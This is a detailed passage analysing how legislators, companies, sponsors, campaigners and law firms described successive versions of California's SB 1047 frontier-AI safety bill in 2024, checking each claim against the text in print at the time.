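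Ball also noticed consequences that summaries of the amendments tended to miss. Developers had to assess each year the risk that their safety plans might not be enough. He expected this to force developers of open models to admit that their models were less secure than closed ones, which opponents of open release could then use. The June text already required the assessment, and the amendments changed only who received it. He also worried that giving the Attorney General an unredacted plan might disclose classified information in breach of federal law. The bill partly addressed this, because it did not apply where federal law overrode it.

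Ball's deepest objection did not depend on any of these clauses. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer. Anthropic had addressed nearly the same comparison in July, agreeing that courts should not blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse to help, and Anthropic thought this gave the developer a duty to try. This reply is weaker for open models, since other people can train the refusals away.

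Ball accepted that if AI became dangerous enough, a law like SB 1047, "particularly as amended", would be among the mildest ways to respond. He did not think it had yet, and he wanted policy to follow known facts instead of predictions. Amodei expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and did not want to wait. Changing the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, or the regulator from a division to an agency, could not settle that disagreement, so Ball could repeat his February objection in September and still describe the bill accurately.

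## Objections from Congress, companies and the governor in August and September 2024

Members of Congress rarely take sides on state bills, but nine California Democrats opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. They wrote most of their criticism while the 3 July version was still the official text, and companies and trade groups kept citing that criticism after the bill changed.

### Zoe Lofgren's letter of 7 August

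Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener to ask that the legislature put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her most specific claim was that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not exist yet.

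The bill did require developers to follow such guidance until 20 June, but after that they only had to consider it, so Lofgren's description was almost seven weeks out of date. Her reason for raising the point still applied, because developers had to test their models for the ability to cause a critical harm, and no standard test could settle whether a model had it.

Lofgren also wrote that developers would have to add kill switches to their AI systems, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time". The July definition of a full shutdown gave the kill-switch claim some support, because it still included "a covered model" without specifying whose. The prediction about entrepreneurs is hard to accept, because many companies already built products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw. People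 who build on open models do so partly because nobody can take the model back, but on the better reading of the July text, the shutdown requirement did not cover downloaded copies.

Lofgren's point about liability was stronger. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse. The July text required the original developer to guard against misuse, including misuse of copies that others had modified below the fine-tuning limit. The final text kept this requirement, with reasonable care as the standard. Lofgren did not mention that a developer would be liable only if it had failed in its own duties, but her objection still applied in August and afterwards.

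Lofgren described the bill as skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. "Existential" was wrong for every version, since each also covered cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. She was right that no version dealt with the other problems. Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that California usually handles such subjects in separate bills, and listed nine that were before the legislature. The two also disagreed about the evidence, which no amendment could have resolved. Lofgren cited research to argue that there was little sign of advanced models causing mass casualties, while Wiener pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

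Amendments also could not make outdated her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or refuse to release models in California, though lighter duties would make this less likely. Her example was Meta, which had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe. That decision supports the fear that companies would withhold models but not the fear that they would move, because, as Wiener replied, the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

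### The eight House Democrats on 15 August

Lofgren then joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in asking Newsom to veto the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted for the August amendments on Thursday 15 August. In a later letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said the members had sent their request that Thursday, before the bill passed out of committee. A San Francisco Chronicle story, which Government Technology republished as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, also put the letter and the vote on the same day. The members therefore could not have taken account of the amendments, and it is fair to judge their letter against the 3 July version of the bill.

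By that test, the letter still contained an outdated claim, because the members repeated Lofgren's sentence about NIST almost word for word. Wiener had replied to her four days earlier, but he disputed only her claim that the guidance did not exist and did not point out that developers no longer had to follow it.

*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (Roll Call, 2024) quotes the members as calling it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do", which no version of the bill required. The members added that it was difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including their privacy. This objection fits the old certificate for the exemption better than the yearly one in the July print, which was mostly about compliance. The privacy concern did not depend on either certificate, because a company can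 guard against misuse by watching what its customers do, and the bill gave companies a reason to watch more closely.

Lofgren and Eshoo's letter to Rivas is dated 19 August, the day the Assembly adopted the amendments. They credited Wiener and the Assembly with improvements made "yesterday". That would have been a Sunday, so they may have drafted the letter on the Friday after the committee's vote. They praised the new public reporting requirements and no longer mentioned kill switches or a duty to follow NIST guidance, but they still thought the bill should not pass.

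Their remaining objections did not depend on provisions that the amendments had removed. They wrote that safety tests were underdeveloped, that the bill would push developers to keep powerful models closed, and that a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. The last point was only partly right. A company that did business in California would have had to comply wherever it published its weights, but the bill would have had little effect on a developer with no business there. They also criticized the narrow scope that Wiener had offered as reassurance, fearing that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator.

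### Encode Justice's reply

Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members the following week. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, called their claim about NIST "incorrect on two counts". The bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and NIST had released detailed guidance on managing the risks of foundation models in July.

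The first correction is right. The members' reading was out of date, because the bill had contained the duty only until 20 June. Gandhi did not mention this, so a reader could easily conclude that the members had invented the duty. The confusion extended beyond opponents. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), a news report of 19 August, listed "adherence to NIST safety standards" among the elements of the new reasonable care standard.

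The second correction concerns NIST's work, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the version of the bill. Wiener had been more careful than Gandhi, conceding to Lofgren that NIST "has not yet issued final guidance" and pointing to a detailed draft on the misuse of foundation models. He also cited NIST's July profile on generative AI, which treats chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern. Lofgren and Eshoo praised NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, which was older than the bill. The members were therefore never right if they meant that NIST had no relevant guidance at all. If they meant guidance on testing the largest models for catastrophic misuse, they were right until July, and in August there was a draft but no final version.

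Gandhi was less fair elsewhere, because he judged the members' letter against a text that did not exist when they wrote it. He replied that developers only had to take "reasonable care", and that anyone who spent over $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility from the original developer. Both provisions came from amendments the committee approved on the day of the letter. He also wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models within the original developer's control, which was clear in the August text but arguable in the July text. These were good reasons for the members to change their minds, but they did not show that the members had misread the bill.

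Gandhi answered the objection that safety testing was immature by arguing that society should not wait for perfect information, and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do similar tests. That is a reasonable answer to people who want to wait, but it does not make the tests reliable. A promise to test also carries less legal risk than a duty to test with reasonable care.

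### Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI

Pelosi's statement followed on 16 August, when the committee had announced the amendments but the website still showed the July text. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and sided with Fei-Fei Li. Pelosi did not identify a clause she wanted changed, so her objection cannot be checked against any version of the bill. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported her making the same criticism on its Forum programme in late August, after the legislature had printed two more versions. The repeated criticism cannot be called outdated, but it gives no sign that she had considered the amendments.

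OpenAI's letter to Wiener, dated 21 August, accurately described the 19 August version of the bill, which was then current (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General and created a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. He did not mention the abolished Frontier Model Division or perjury. He mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have more expertise. He added that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that differing state laws would slow innovation.

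In a press release that Longterm Wiki preserves as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly true. OpenAI did object to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks, but redrafting their powers would not have met the objection, because OpenAI did not want any state to do this work.

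The preference for federal action did not depend on the bill's wording, so amendments could not make it outdated, and it has to be judged on whether Congress was likely to act. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that one would come, since Congress had not even passed a data privacy law. Gandhi added that if Congress did act, it could override California's law. Lofgren and Eshoo replied, in effect, that some issues are too national to leave to a state even while Congress has not acted. They had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override, but thought the state should defer to the federal government in this case.

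After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and the other members to lead on a national law, starting with parts of SB 1047 that they had supported, such as whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### How one letter became grounds for the next

Opponents cited one another throughout August. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, presented Li's article and Lofgren's letter together. Pelosi then cited Li and the House members. OpenAI quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi and the delegation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna. By 29 August, CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, was citing Pelosi and the eight members among its reasons for concern.

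OpenAI wrote that Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, and members of the delegation had warned of "significant unintended consequences that could stifle innovation and harm the U.S. AI ecosystem", but Pelosi had attributed that warning to Li, a professor.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who co-wrote *Lies and deception*, traced the chain of citations from Li and the House letter through Pelosi to OpenAI. The article presents the chain as a way of laundering false claims, which Andreessen Horowitz often started and more reputable people repeated. The citations are real, but they don't establish where each claim began. For example, the article doesn't attribute the claim about NIST to the firm. Several people could have reached the same objection by reading the same bill or talking to the same companies. The article also treats Li's kill switch claim as simply false, although the July definition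 gave it some support.

Most outdated claims about the bill's text did not spread widely. The NIST claim appeared in Lofgren's letter and again in the House members' letter, which she led, but OpenAI did not repeat it. OpenAI quoted Lofgren on innovation driving California's prosperity and on companies leaving the state, points that amendments could not make outdated.

OpenAI wrote, without giving the date of their letter, that the members had urged a veto if the bill passed "in its current form". On 15 August that form was the July print, which the legislature had replaced by 21 August. OpenAI could accurately have cited Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August, which opposed the bill "even as amended", but only two of the eight members had signed it. The other six may well have opposed the amended bill too, but the earlier letter isn't evidence that they did.

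### Old text on a campaign page

The trade association Chamber of Progress collected arguments and quotations from opponents on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page is undated, so it has to be matched to a version of the bill by its wording. It quotes a requirement that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one, which is the test for the limited duty exemption in the 5 June print. That print was current for 15 days. But the page also responds to Wiener's denial, in his letter of 1 July, that the bill threatened developers with prison. The bill therefore probably no longer contained the exemption by the time the page took its present form.

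| Claim on the page | Prints it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone developing a covered model must affirm, before testing, that it has no hazardous capability | None; developers could train without the exemption | Wrong for every version |
| Developers must send the Frontier Model Division a certificate under penalty of perjury | 7 February to 3 July | Overtaken from 19 August |
| Open developers assume "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining of their models | Closest to 7 February to 16 May, when fine-tuning had no limit | Partly overtaken from 5 June |
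| Original models carry duties that derivatives escape | All, in different forms | Still applied |
| The bill is an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because code is speech | All | Still applied; a question for the courts |

The claim about original models and derivatives was accurate, but Chamber of Progress oddly concluded that the difference favoured large companies, which it said preferred derivatives, over start-ups. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model is also working with a derivative, and training a covered model from scratch took more than $100 million of computing power.

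The page also reprints an example by Dean Ball in which an attacker writes his own malicious code but asks a chatbot for a convincing email, uses it to steal passwords, and breaks into a wastewater plant. Ball warned that the chatbot's developer might face a perjury investigation. The perjury clause never punished a developer for failing to foresee a harm, and the attack would probably not have counted as a critical harm by the model. Under the California Legislature's final text, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out or gives "precise instructions" for it, and writing the email does neither. Prosecutors could have argued that the attack belonged in the open-ended category of other grave harms, but only if the damage was on the same catastrophic scale.

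Chamber of Progress knew about the August amendments. In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), it announced a joint letter it had signed with NetChoice, the R Street Institute and others. R Street's copy, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledges "several amendments in good faith" and bases its case on the bill's regulation of model development, which had not changed. In September, however, Chamber of Progress still had a page that quoted deleted clauses without warning readers that they had been removed.

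The California Chamber of Commerce described the bill's main safety standard wrongly in the letter it sent Newsom on 6 September, two weeks after the last amendments. It had less excuse than the House members, who had written before the new text existed. In *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), the Chamber and its allies objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". No version had required a guarantee, and the final text made a developer's liability depend largely on whether it had taken reasonable care, which is a test of culpability. Their complaint about kill switches still applied to models that a developer controlled.

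Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, made a more careful version of this objection to Roll Call after the veto. He said that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The final text did allow this, because testing was only one of the developer's duties, though good tests would have helped its defence. But he overstated the bill's reach when he added that it made "anybody who creates anything" responsible for what happened downstream, since the duties fell only on developers of covered models.

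### The veto message

Newsom was responding to the enrolled text of 3 September, which *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) summarised accurately. The message did not mention perjury, the Frontier Model Division, kill switches or open models. All of his reasons for the veto concerned the final bill or AI policy in general.

| Reason for the veto | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones may be as dangerous | Thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Applied |
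| It ignores whether a system works in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data | None of these affects whether a model is covered | Applied |
| It applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system | Duties attach to the model, whatever its use, but some vary with its risk | Applied, with some exaggeration |
| A framework has to keep pace with the technology | The agency can reset compute thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar floors | Partly answered by the text |
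| The bill lacks an empirical analysis of where AI is heading | No clause | No amendment to the duties could answer it |

Earlier concessions to critics had strengthened Newsom's first reason, that the bill missed small models. On 5 June the legislature dropped the performance test, which could bring in models below 10^26 FLOP, and added the $100 million floor, partly to reassure small companies. The old test would have covered more of the models Newsom had in mind, but it would not have fully met his objection, because it measured general performance and he was also worried about specialised models.

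His complaint about basic functions was also stronger because the Assembly had removed the exemption for models that lacked dangerous capabilities in June. Under the final text, the developer of a large but harmless model needed a safety plan and yearly audits even if people used the model only to summarise emails. The exemption would have made no difference for a capable model, because it depended on the model's capabilities rather than how customers used it.

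Newsom and Wiener disagreed most over Newsom's view that rules should take account of how people used a system. That approach suits hospitals and banks, where software might make a bad decision. It works less well for a general-purpose model that a stranger might use to help make a weapon, because the developer may have deployed the model only as an ordinary chatbot. Newsom's alternative could therefore miss the risk that the bill was mainly about. He was still right that the bill used size as an imperfect stand-in for danger.

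Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom's reasoning was close to hers on the first point, but he had sided with Wiener on the second. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

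## How the author's letters and the sponsors' fact sheets kept up with the text

Wiener and the sponsors spent much of 2024 correcting other people's descriptions of SB 1047. Their campaign website included two open letters from Wiener, his reply to Lofgren, an explanatory page and an overview of the August amendments. The Assembly's privacy committee also published corrections in June.

| Document | Version in print | Version it names | Text it offers for checking | Next print |
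|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's open letter, 20 May | 16 May | None | No clause quoted | 5 June |
| Committee analysis, 18 June | 5 June | 5 June, "as proposed to be amended" | Most of the proposed text | 20 June |
| Wiener's letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, 1 July | 20 June | None | One definition quoted | 3 July |
| Sponsors' explanatory page, undated | Closest to 5 June | None | Link to the full text | 20 June |
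| Sponsors' overview, mid-August | 3 July | Amendments of 15 August | Refers to text still to come | 19 August |

None of the five documents has "myth" or "fact" in its title. Wiener's July letter comes closest, with headings such as "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups". Wiener wrote new letters when the bill changed, so only the explanatory page needed regular revision.

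Critics tended to respond to earlier versions of the bill, while Wiener more often described provisions that were not yet in the text, because he knew what he meant the bill to do and which changes he was planning.

### The open letter of 20 May

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) answered what he called a flurry of posts on social media. He wrote that he was considering amendments to the bill's definitions of covered model and derivative model. The 5 June version changed both definitions 16 days later.

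Wiener described the bill as applying only to the most expensive models, "today costing over $100 million dollars", though the 16 May version had no cost floor. Read closely, the sentence was compatible with the text, because "today" made it a statement about prices and Wiener put the bill's actual tests, 10^26 FLOP or "similar capabilities", in brackets straight after it. But a hurried reader would have thought that a $60 million training run was exempt, which it was not until June. The price was also doubtful, since one of Jack Clark's two estimates for 10^26 FLOP was $70 million.

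Wiener's account of the shutdown duty had less support in the bill's text. He wrote that the duty ended once a developer had open-sourced a model, and that his team had "deliberately crafted" it so that open-source developers could comply. The team may well have had that aim, but the definition of a shutdown still covered copies held by "a person" and did not reflect the aim until 5 June.

He also wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". But the bill required developers to refrain from training or releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, and further down the same letter he explained that the Attorney General could sometimes stop a company from doing either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later gave his claim some support when it consulted a dictionary definition of "refrain" and concluded that the release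 clause arguably required a developer only to try its best. The committee replaced the clause with a plain prohibition, so from 20 June the bill did ban the release of unreasonably risky models. In July, Wiener made the narrower and accurate claim that the bill did not ban "models above a certain size".

One reassurance in the letter became outdated within a month. Wiener told developers that if they tested a model and found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities, they were "in the clear". Apart from omitting the safety margin, that was a fair summary of the limited duty exemption. After 20 June, the same developer had the full set of duties. Anyone who relied on the letter in July would have been using an outdated version of the bill, as were the critics still attacking the exemption.

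The letter was still in use in August. On the 8th, Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener together with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that build and share open models. They quoted his praise of open sourcing and objected to the bill "as currently written". This was a careful use of an old document, because they took from it only a commitment, which no amendment could make outdated, and directed their objection at the current text.

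### The committee sets the record straight

Unlike anything the sponsors published, the privacy committee's analysis reproduced most of the text it described. A sceptical reader could check the committee's claim that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million against the proposed definition, and find that the line on fine-tuning specified no cost.

The committee also wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was true in the usual sense, since no state office had to approve a model. But the committee's amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. An opponent could reasonably have called that a licence issued by a private company. Wiener repeated the denial on 1 July, writing that developers did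 not need "permission or a license from the government", and neither he nor the committee mentioned the certificate when making the denial.

Other statements in the same passage are opinions, such as that the requirements were "not onerous", although the committee offered them as part of the record it was correcting.

### The letter of 1 July, claim by claim

Wiener set out to answer a letter from Y Combinator that had become public by 23 June, when Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted from it. Roughly 140 AI start-ups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the signatories welcomed the amendments made so far before setting out four remaining concerns. Wiener's reply, *Response to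 inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, also addressed statements by Andreessen Horowitz.

| Claim | Wiener's correction | What the correction rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Perjury requires a knowing lie | Claim wrong for every version |
| The bill creates new liability for start-ups | It does not cover start-ups, and existing law is broader | The June cost floor, and a mistaken account of when the state could sue |
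| Companies will leave California | The bill applies to anyone doing business there | A prediction answered with a rule that the definitions do not state |
| The bill could cover ordinary software, such as a search algorithm | The compute and cost thresholds rule this out | Claim wrong for every version |
| The terms are vague | Critics should suggest better ones | No correction |
| The compute threshold is arbitrary | The Division can change it | An amendment of 20 June |
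| The kill switch and safety tests could amount to a ban on open source | The shutdown duty ends when a model leaves the developer's possession | The June amendments, though Wiener believed it had always been so |

Wiener's correction about jail is the strongest, and Brookings later reached the same conclusion about perjury. It was weaker when he applied it to Andreessen Horowitz. He called it misleading to say that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", but that version of the bill imposed both, as he went on to concede for people who lie to the government. In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz ended the disputed statement differently, with "on startups and their founders". The statement was accurate with the ending Wiener quoted, but the firm's own version is easier to criticise, since few start-ups would have trained a covered model.

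Wiener reached the right conclusion about ordinary software but worded his argument carelessly. He wrote that "frontier model" was "not a term used in SB 1047", although the bill created a Frontier Model Division and a Board of Frontier Models. He could have said instead that the bill attached no duties to the term.

Wiener's answer on the compute threshold did depend on new text, which he called "recent amendments". Y Combinator may have written its letter before those amendments were in print. Even with them, his answer did not fully address Y Combinator's argument that counting operations might not capture what future models could do, because the Division could change the number of operations but could not replace compute with another measure.

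The argument about companies leaving the state was mostly a forecast, and each side cited evidence that no amendment could affect. Wiener recalled that people had predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. The two sides also disagreed about whom the bill covered. Y Combinator had written that the bill "as written" would not burden companies outside California. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill contained no such condition, and the definitions of "developer" and "person" that the committee printed do not mention California. Wiener was probably right about the practical result, at least for a company that offers its model to Californians, but he was describing how courts might apply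 the bill. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that developers could escape the bill by moving away, which does not follow if they keep selling to Californians.

The letter also did not address a claim that Wiener could have answered easily. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by Andreessen Horowitz on 19 June, Midha (2024) wrote that developers would have to certify their models before training began. The certificate was part of an optional exemption, which was removed from the bill on 20 June.

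### When the Attorney General could sue

The most serious error in Wiener's July letter was his claim that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer of a covered model failed to test it or to reduce the risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". He was trying to show that the bill created less liability than existing law.

The text in print allowed civil penalties without any harm, and injunctions where there was an imminent threat. Other documents from the bill's own side contradict him. In May, Wiener had written that the Attorney General could seek damages after a catastrophe and "can also seek civil penalties", which he listed separately. The privacy committee's June summary also lists the penalty separately, after a sentence limiting other remedies to cases of harm or imminent risk. Calvin, summarising the August amendments for the sponsors, wrote that developers could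 "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, which implies that the earlier text had no such limit.

Wiener may have been thinking of how an Attorney General would behave in practice, since he had predicted in the May letter that the office would use its power sparingly. But "if and only if" describes what the law permits. The statement was also quoted more widely than most of the letter. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted it in Fortune on 15 July, when the 3 July print was current, without comparing it with the bill. Eight days later, Anthropic objected that the state could seek large penalties before any harm occurred. This was accurate, but a reader who had seen only Wiener's letter would have thought it false.

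The comparison with existing law was also weak because the bill could increase a developer's liability even if the liability it added was narrower. Wiener was right that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. But the committee's summary describes the bill's duties as cumulative, meaning that they came on top of duties under other laws. Andreessen Horowitz made the general point that the bill expanded liability, but supported it partly with the rule that a contract can bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That rule matters little for the harms at issue, because the victims of a biological attack have no contract with the developer.

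### The sponsors' explanatory page

The sponsors' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* defines a covered model in two different ways. In the summary at the top, a model must exceed 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which is the rule from 5 June onwards. In one of the questions and answers below, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP "and other models with similar capabilities", which is the spring rule. Someone evidently updated the summary and missed the answer.

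Nearly everything else on the page fits the 5 June print:

- Most precautions apply only to a model "self-assessed to be risky", which reflects the exemption that the Assembly removed on 20 June.
- Developers report to the Department of Technology, which housed the Division until the same date.
- Developers of derivative models have no new duties. From 20 June, anyone who did enough fine-tuning was a developer with duties of their own.
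- Autonomous crime counts only if it causes $500 million of damage, with no mention of mass casualties as an alternative.

The page therefore probably had its last thorough revision during the 15 days in June when that print was current. The Chamber of Progress campaign page quotes the same print, so for a time both sides were describing that version of the bill to the public. A copy of the sponsors' page saved in January 2026, more than a year after the veto, still had all these statements. The link to the full text at the bottom of the page helped only readers willing to compare the two.

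The sponsors' page included an outdated statement that developers of risky models had to "follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology" before training. Lofgren and the other House Democrats made essentially the same claim in August, and Gandhi, writing for one of the sponsors, called it incorrect, which by then it was. But the statement was still on the sponsors' page in 2026, so it was almost certainly there when he wrote. There is no evidence that anyone in Lofgren's office had read the page, but a congressional aide who looked up the bill there would have found the same error.

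The page could also make the bill sound stricter than it was. According to the page, open-source developers could release a covered model if they reasonably determined that it did not have "specific, highly hazardous capabilities". But the spring and early June texts also let developers release a model with such capabilities if its safeguards left no unreasonable risk.

### The August overview

Calvin's overview was the clearest of the sponsors' documents about which version of the bill it described. He named the set of amendments in the title and warned that the official text was still to come. Several entries explained the old rule before the new one, so a reader who knew only the July bill could see what had changed. For example, he wrote that developers previously had to detail their tests before training and would now have to record them before release.

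The overview's weakness was that for the first few days nobody outside the negotiations could check it against the clauses. Opponents responded differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic said it would review the "bill language as it becomes available", Meta declined to discuss the amendments, and Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance". Wald may have been right about some of them, but on 16 August he had only announcements to judge by. Anthropic's caution made more sense, because the details it cared about, such as when a court could grant an injunction, depended on the bill's exact wording.

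Once the text was out, a supporter could describe the bill more accurately. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a question-and-answer sheet from a group that works on risks from advanced AI, lists the bill under further reading as "updated 8/19/2024". It also gets the remedies nearly right. It says developers would face no civil penalties without harm or an imminent risk, though a court could order them to fix a dangerous flaw before a critical harm occurred. It misses one exception, the penalty for punishing a whistleblower. A newer print appeared three days after the listed date with no differences that mattered, and because the sheet gave that date, a reader could discover the newer print and check this.

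### Intentions and words

In a general reply to Wiener's corrections on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it did not doubt his intentions, but that several of his legal claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading of the proposed bill in its current form". Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, made a similar point more gently to the Los Angeles Times that month, saying Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" but still worried about what the bill would do.

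This reply has a good deal of support. Several times Wiener described a rule that the legislature printed only later.

| Wiener's description | Text in print that day | When the text caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May: covered models cost over $100 million | No cost floor | 5 June |
| 20 May: no shutdown duty once a model is open-sourced | Copies in the possession of "a person" | 5 June; arguable again from 20 June until 19 August |
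| 1 July: the state can sue only after a catastrophe | Penalties without harm; injunctions for an imminent threat | Partly, on 19 August |
| 11 August: the bill covers altered models only if "overhauled at significant expense" | A compute limit with no dollar floor | 19 August |

The pattern is evidence of Wiener's good faith, because he kept amending the bill to match what he had told people. But the later amendments do not make his descriptions accurate at the time he gave them. A developer has to comply with the text that the governor signs, and in July nobody could be sure that the next amendment would come.

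How much the author's intention matters also depends on how clear the clause is. The firm noted that courts start from the ordinary meaning of words and turn to a law's purpose and legislative history when the meaning is unclear. The June definition of a full shutdown was unclear, so evidence of what the drafters wanted would have helped a judge interpret it. The committee's analysis was better evidence than Wiener's letter to two investment firms, because legislators had the analysis before them when they voted. The clause on civil penalties was clear, so no statement of intent could have added a condition that a catastrophe occur.

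The firm challenged Wiener on fine-tuning, the shutdown duty and the perjury clause, but it never quoted his sentence about suing only after a catastrophe, which was the plainest conflict between his letter and the bill. It was also selective on fine-tuning, attacking his statement that only models costing over $100 million were covered. That shortened version of the rule was wrong, but he had described the rule fairly earlier in the same letter, writing that a developer could also come under the bill by using "massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model".

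Wiener took up only some of the firm's criticism. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, sent to Lofgren nine days later, his description of the models the bill covered now included altered models. But he repeated that the bill was "clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession, although the firm had just shown him the line that made this unclear. Although he hoped his reply would "ensure we are talking about the same bill", he wrote that the bill addressed "hazardous capabilities", a term it had stopped defining on 20 June.

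Other supporters then treated Wiener's account as proof of what the bill required. Lovely rebutted the firm's claim about open source by quoting Wiener's explanation of the shutdown clause, but the dispute was over whether that explanation matched the text. The same article says the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. Until 5 June, however, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Some of the complaints about having to prove a model safe probably started with that wording.

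## How law firms, newsletters and reporters tracked the text

Someone who wanted to understand SB 1047 in the last week of August 2024 could read the 22 August print, which turned out to be the final text, or rely on someone else's description. Many descriptions online were months old. Some writers had covered the bill only once, some wrote a new account after each round of amendments, and some edited what they had already published.

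### Law firms

A law firm's note to clients usually describes one version of a bill. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* is undated, but it explains the "positive safety determination" and calls the bill the "Systems Act". On 16 April, the legislature dropped the term and removed the name from the bill's heading. The note is still online, with no warning that the text later changed.

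A reader of this note in late August would have correctly learned that developers needed a written safety protocol and safeguards against misuse, and could not use a model if the risk was too high. But the reader would also have wrongly thought that developers had to make a safety determination before training, and that a Frontier Model Division would open in the Department of Technology. The note gives no size or cost threshold, so small companies could not have learned from it that the bill did not cover them.

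Foley & Lardner's note misstated the bill even when it was new. The firm wrote that a developer needed a "reasonable belief" that its model had no hazardous capability, but the bill required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility", which is harder. The firm later summarised the July text for its clients, but the old note doesn't mention the newer one. The only hint of the old note's age is a remark that the bill had "a long way to go".

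Pillsbury, another law firm, described the version of the bill awaiting Newsom's decision. Its note mentions a speech he gave on 17 September, so it appeared too late to help readers in August. It correctly describes the compute and cost thresholds, the audits from 2026, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the statement of compliance that had replaced the sworn certificate.

It also contains several errors:

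- It puts "hazardous capabilities" in quotation marks as something developers had to keep from users, although the bill had not defined that term since 20 June.
- It has the bill establishing the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. The bill would have created a consortium inside the agency to plan CalCompute.
- It states that developers had to be able to trace harms back to the user. The duty was to make a model's actions traceable to the model.
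- It gives the penalties of 10 and 30 percent of the compute cost without the condition, added in August, that a violation had to cause harm or an imminent risk.

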